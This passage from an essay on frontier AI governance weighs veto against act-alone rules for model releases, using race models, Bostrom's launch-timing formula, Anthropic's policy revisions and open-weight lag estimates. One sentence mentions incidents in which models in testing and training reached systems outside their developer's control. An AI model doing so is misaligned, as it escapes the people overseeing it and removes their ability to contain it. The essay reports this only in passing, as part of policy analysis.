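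The selection effect works against this veto too, because the most suspicious rival decides. Suppose that each of three rivals has a 5% chance of mistaking a harmless project for a bid for dominance. Each project then has a 14% chance of being misjudged by at least one rival, and a country may run many projects. A state that wrongly attacks a data centre destroys property and may start a war, whereas towns that wrongly veto a good fish lose only its benefit. The symmetry between the two rules assumed that a block leaves things as they were, so the expected loss from mistaken sabotage can be much larger than the formula for vetoes implies. The attack itself falls under the one-can-act rule, since any one rival can launch it and may be unable to undo it.

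Deterrence can restrain a government that expects its rivals to discover a project in time to respond. It works best against projects that need large, visible facilities for months. A state could wreck the data centre where a rival was training its next model, but it could not take back weights that the rival had already published.

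## Judging the expected harm of frontier AI decisions under each rule

Any one developer can publish a model's weights, so we know which rule applies and roughly what N is. The expected harm also depends on what releases are worth, how well developers judge them, and whether the developers want the same thing. Frontier AI has no equivalent of the cancer-trial records, because the outcome people fear most has not happened. Where a number is missing, we can still calculate how large it would have to be to change the answer.

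### What a release is worth

The strongest argument for going ahead takes into account the harm of waiting. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) asks when people alive today should want someone to launch an AI far more capable than humans. It assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it still raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so x can be as high as 97%. Bostrom compares this to a patient considering risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

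Compared with never launching, success is worth 1,360 years per person and disaster costs 40. Even a pool of launches that mostly ended in disaster would have a positive average, and a permanent veto would be a terrible mistake. But most of the blocks available in AI only delay a launch, so the more useful comparison is between launching now and waiting a little. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk of disaster. In Bostrom's basic timing model, launching at once beats a short wait only if

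Risk of disaster < (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the limit is 19%, far below 97%. The best delay is about eight months at a starting risk of 20% and about nine years at 50%.

Bostrom counts only people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work. For someone who counts them, ordinary deaths make waiting much less harmful, because later generations would still get the benefits. The main harm of waiting is then the chance that something else wipes out humanity first. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the risk of launching against that background risk. He concludes that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors should accept more risk. In the formula, this means replacing m₀ with the yearly background risk of extinction and dropping m₁. The last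 column below assumes an illustrative background risk of 0.1% a year.

| Yearly fall in risk from safety work | Acceptable risk, counting people alive today | Acceptable risk, counting humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 0.14% |

Two developers who both put the risk at 5%, and both expect it to fall by 10% a year, would therefore reach opposite decisions if one used the middle column and the other used the last. Averaging their estimates wouldn't help, since the estimates already agree. Bostrom adds that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable, so people's interests conflict even within the middle column. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58, worries about being killed in an AI disaster before he reaches 65. He calls the accelerationist position "abhorrent"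 in present circumstances, so people who care about those now living can still disagree about the size of the risk.

Ordinary releases involve smaller stakes. Most presumably do some good, and a few might help someone do something terrible. Suppose six developers can each publish such a model, each would approve a good release 90% of the time, and a catastrophic release does 1,000 times as much harm as a good one does good. As in Sah and Stiglitz's comparison, the choice of rule matters only when the six disagree about a release. The table shows how common catastrophic releases would have to be for vetoes to do better, and for the one-can-act rule to do net harm.

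| Chance that a developer approves a catastrophic release | Vetoes are better above | One-can-act does net harm above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 release in 126 | 1 in 60 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 470 |
| 30% | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 880 |

At 10,000 times the gain, all these rates would be about ten times lower. A clean record helps little at this scale. Three hundred releases without a catastrophe would rule out a rate above 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, but ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,900 would take about 5,600 such releases. The next model is also usually more capable than any in the record.

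Vetoes can also cause harm that the table leaves out, because it assumes that a blocked release leaves the world as it was. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. A pause that comes too early may make people less willing to pause later, when it would help. An exemption for national security could move the work into the military. Hardware and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that progress afterwards is sudden, and a brief moratorium could become permanent. Bostrom, whose slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", thinks the best time for a pause is probably a short period after a very capable system exists and before its full deployment, when researchers can study the real system and safety work should go fastest.

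In this calculation, Bostrom's argument favours letting developers act alone while they build, and allowing vetoes on deployment that expire after some months. Letting them build alone without conditions is hard to accept after the incidents of July and September, when models in testing and training reached systems outside their developer's control.

### How well anyone can judge a model

Anthropic's experience gives some idea of how noisy judgments of risk can be. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, tied stricter safeguards to predefined capability levels. When it revised the policy in February, Anthropic (2026) reported that the levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In biology, its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk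 is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

More testing reduces noise only if it finishes before the next model arrives. In unclear cases, Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards, which amounts to a stricter threshold. It also admitted that its own uncertainty was a weak basis for asking other companies and governments to act.

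Evaluators also disagree about simpler questions, such as how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the average lag at four months for January to May 2026. It counted an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model was significantly better. Requiring the open model to score higher would make the lag six months. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in October. *How far behind are open models* found that the lag is almost twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones, perhaps because some developers tune their models to the public tests.

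Some of these errors are shared. The newsletter Interconnects compares Epoch's estimates with those of CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, and argues that the choice of benchmarks has a huge effect on the measured gap. It also points out that both organisations test coding with a much simpler set-up than the tools that models learn to use in training. Averaging the two estimates would reduce the error from benchmark choice, but not the error from the simpler set-up, because both estimates share it.

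None of this measures σ for a release decision, which would require separate judgments of the same models and a record of how they turned out. But the calculation does show how accurate the judgments need to be. If one release in a hundred would be catastrophic and the last table's other assumptions are unchanged, the one-can-act rule beats vetoes only when each developer would approve fewer than 0.8% of the catastrophic releases. It does net harm when each would approve more than 1.7%.

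If all six relied on the same tests and always reached the same verdict, the second limit would rise to about 9%. Given how often Anthropic's tests left it unsure, it seems optimistic to assume that present methods catch more than 99% of dangerous models, though they may well catch the obvious ones.

### Honest error or rivalry

So far the six developers have wanted the same thing and have disagreed only because of errors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead models teams that make no errors about the danger but each prefer to win. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and m, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and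 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is its enmity towards the others. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including its own. A small cut in safety, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/m, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance when s × e/m = 1/n, which gives

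Chance of disaster = 1 − m/(e × n)

or zero if m is at least e × n. If every team knows all the capabilities, the leader cuts safety just enough to make it not worth the second team's while to compete, so the risk depends on how close the second team is. Here are the results for m = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if nobody knows the capabilities | Disaster if everyone knows them |
|---|---|---|---|
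| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 67% | 72% |
| 6 | 1 | 83% | 86% |

In the unilateralist's curse, the harm disappears as the errors shrink to zero. In the race model, teams make no errors about the danger, yet two bitter rivals with full information still cause a disaster two times in three. Better information about rivals raises the risk, because teams that know they are close take fewer safety precautions. *Information Hazards in AI Races* qualifies this result, since teams may also learn that they are far apart and compete less.

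Those teams choose a safety level once, whereas real companies can watch each other and respond. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses two firms that can each stop for good at any time. A disaster would end both firms' profits. In a simple case of the model, suppose a year of progress raises a firm's profits by 30% and lowers its rival's by 10%. If both progress, each firm's profits rise by 20% a year, so the two would do best jointly to stop once the risk of disaster reaches 20% a year. But each firm considers only its own 30% gain, so they don't stop until the risk reaches 30%.

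That result assumes each firm sees immediately when the other stops. If they find out too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops. A firm also has less reason to stop first if it thinks its rival may be the kind that never stops, and below some level of trust every equilibrium ends in disaster.

In a second model, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let firms slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Racing creates a risk only when capability is ahead of safety. In the simplest version, where that risk is constant, two equal firms starting level with safety earn at least as much by keeping pace with it as by racing if

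Yearly risk of disaster ≥ (1 − g) × (yearly growth in profits when both race)

where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of top development speed. With the 20% growth from before and g = 0.5, the two firms would both rather race at any risk below 10% a year. This is because they count only their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted society's losses.

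At somewhat higher risks, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. When the risk is high enough, only pacing is an equilibrium. Faster safety research helps, but it doesn't remove the racing equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can. Secrecy about internal models makes pacing harder, since a firm can gain a larger lead before its rival notices.

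Other work disagrees about whether racing is rational. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a "fatalistic equilibrium" in which competitors race however large the shared catastrophe would be. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects to the view that the contest is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing increases several risks and makes opponents more likely to race, and that advocates of racing may overestimate the prize. If that is right, a developer that races is also making an error, though about its own interests, and evidence might change its mind.

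Honest error differs from rivalry in what would change the developer's decision. An honest optimist should reconsider after seeing that other evaluators found the same model dangerous, while a developer in a race will reconsider if its rivals stop, even if it learns nothing new about the model. Statements by two chief executives fit the second description. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so," and Amodei said he would prefer that as well. Someone who thought the work was safe enough would have little reason to want everyone to stop.

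A company's behaviour is better evidence than its statements, which are easy to make. If a company with a short lead accepts test results that it would have found too worrying with a long lead, the cause is rivalry. Rivalry can also bias a company's estimate of the risk, because a company that needs to release soon may persuade itself that the risk is small. Sharing estimates with equally hurried rivals would not remove this bias.

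### What one developer's restraint achieves

If six developers each have a 10% chance of publishing a dangerous model, one developer's promise never to publish only slightly lowers the chance that any of them will, from 47% to 41%. With two developers at the frontier, the same promise would nearly halve the chance, from 19% to 10%. Restraint can also spread. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first scaling policy. If one developer's promise also made the other five more careful, so that each one's chance fell from 10% to 7%, the total would fall to 30%, with most of the drop coming from imitation.

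The lag of open models behind closed ones gives a rough measure of how long a developer can delay the spread of a capability by keeping its best model's weights private. Epoch AI estimates this lag at about four months. The average capability gap was 8 points on Epoch's index (90% interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch thinks the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers don't always release their best models.

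A lag of a few months is long enough if defenders finish their repairs before open models catch up. Suppose that software companies need five months with a new model to find and repair the security holes it can exploit. If open models catch up after four months, there is one dangerous month, but if they take six or seven, there is none. The difference between Epoch's general estimate and its cyber estimate could therefore decide whether a developer's restraint works. Holding back a model does much more good if the developer also gives defenders early access.

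Developers can also use the lag as an excuse for publishing. If an equally capable open model will appear in four months anyway, publishing now affects only those four months, and a developer can tell itself that the decision hardly matters. But several developers could reason this way at once, and if none of them published, the equally capable model might not appear.

Developers that keep their models private face a related decision about whether to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first scaling policy, in 2023, promised to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The February 2026 version dropped this promise. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes the company's reason, which was that if one developer paused while others went ahead without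 strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *TIME* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's own safety goals are public but not binding, and the company promises risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. It argues that companies can't implement some of the strictest safeguards alone, and cites a RAND report that calls the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible". The policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), had reached version 3.4 by July.

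The argument against pausing alone is sound only under a condition that one can write down. If a careful developer pauses, it removes the risk of its own release. It may also make a careless rival's release more likely, for instance because customers and staff move to the rival. When the risks are small, pausing lowers the total if

(Rise in the chance of a careless release) × (risk of that release) < (risk of the careful release)

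If a rival's careless release would be three times as dangerous as the developer's own, pausing increases expected harm only if it raises the chance of the careless release by more than about 33 percentage points. If the rival would have released its model at the same time anyway, the pause removes the risk from the developer's release without adding any. A longer pause makes the developer more likely to lose its place at the frontier, along with whatever influence it has on other developers.

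Bostrom finds a short pause by a developer with a lead relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thinks it is unclear who is ahead now, and that any lead is only a few months. So a developer at the frontier has time to wait for a test that takes weeks, but probably not for a laboratory trial that takes a year.

### Too many can act, too many can block, or it's a race

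The position that **too many can act** is strongest for publishing model weights. Nobody can recall published weights, more developers become able to publish within months, and current tests can't show that the rate of missed dangers is as low as the one-can-act rule requires. A series of models that developers rated safer than independent evaluators did would support the position if the models' later record showed that the evaluators were right, and weaken it if the developers were.

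**Too many can block.** This position is strongest when a developer can withdraw its model if something goes wrong, and when the model's benefits are large and would come soon. According to Bostrom, 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes that advanced AI might reduce. Evidence for the position would be blocked models that were later released unchanged, did no harm, and would have been worth having earlier. Neither of this year's best-known blocks fits that description well. Fable 5 came back with new filters, and OpenAI replaced GPT-6.1 Astra with a successor that had stronger safeguards. The delays may still have been too long, but both blocks led to changes that the developers thought worth making.

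**Developers are in a race.** On this view, noise in their risk estimates hardly matters, because competitors would release even if they all knew the risk. The best evidence is that Anthropic explained its policy change mainly by what other developers would do, and that the chief executives want a pause that includes everyone. But Anthropic also blamed the ambiguity of its tests, so its case supports the first position as well.

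Embedded evaluators could help distinguish the last position from the first. If developers pooled their test results, agreed that a model was dangerous, and one of them released it anyway, the unilateralist's curse could not explain the decision. If that developer instead held back after seeing the others' results, sharing information would have been enough to prevent the release, without anyone having to verify a pause.
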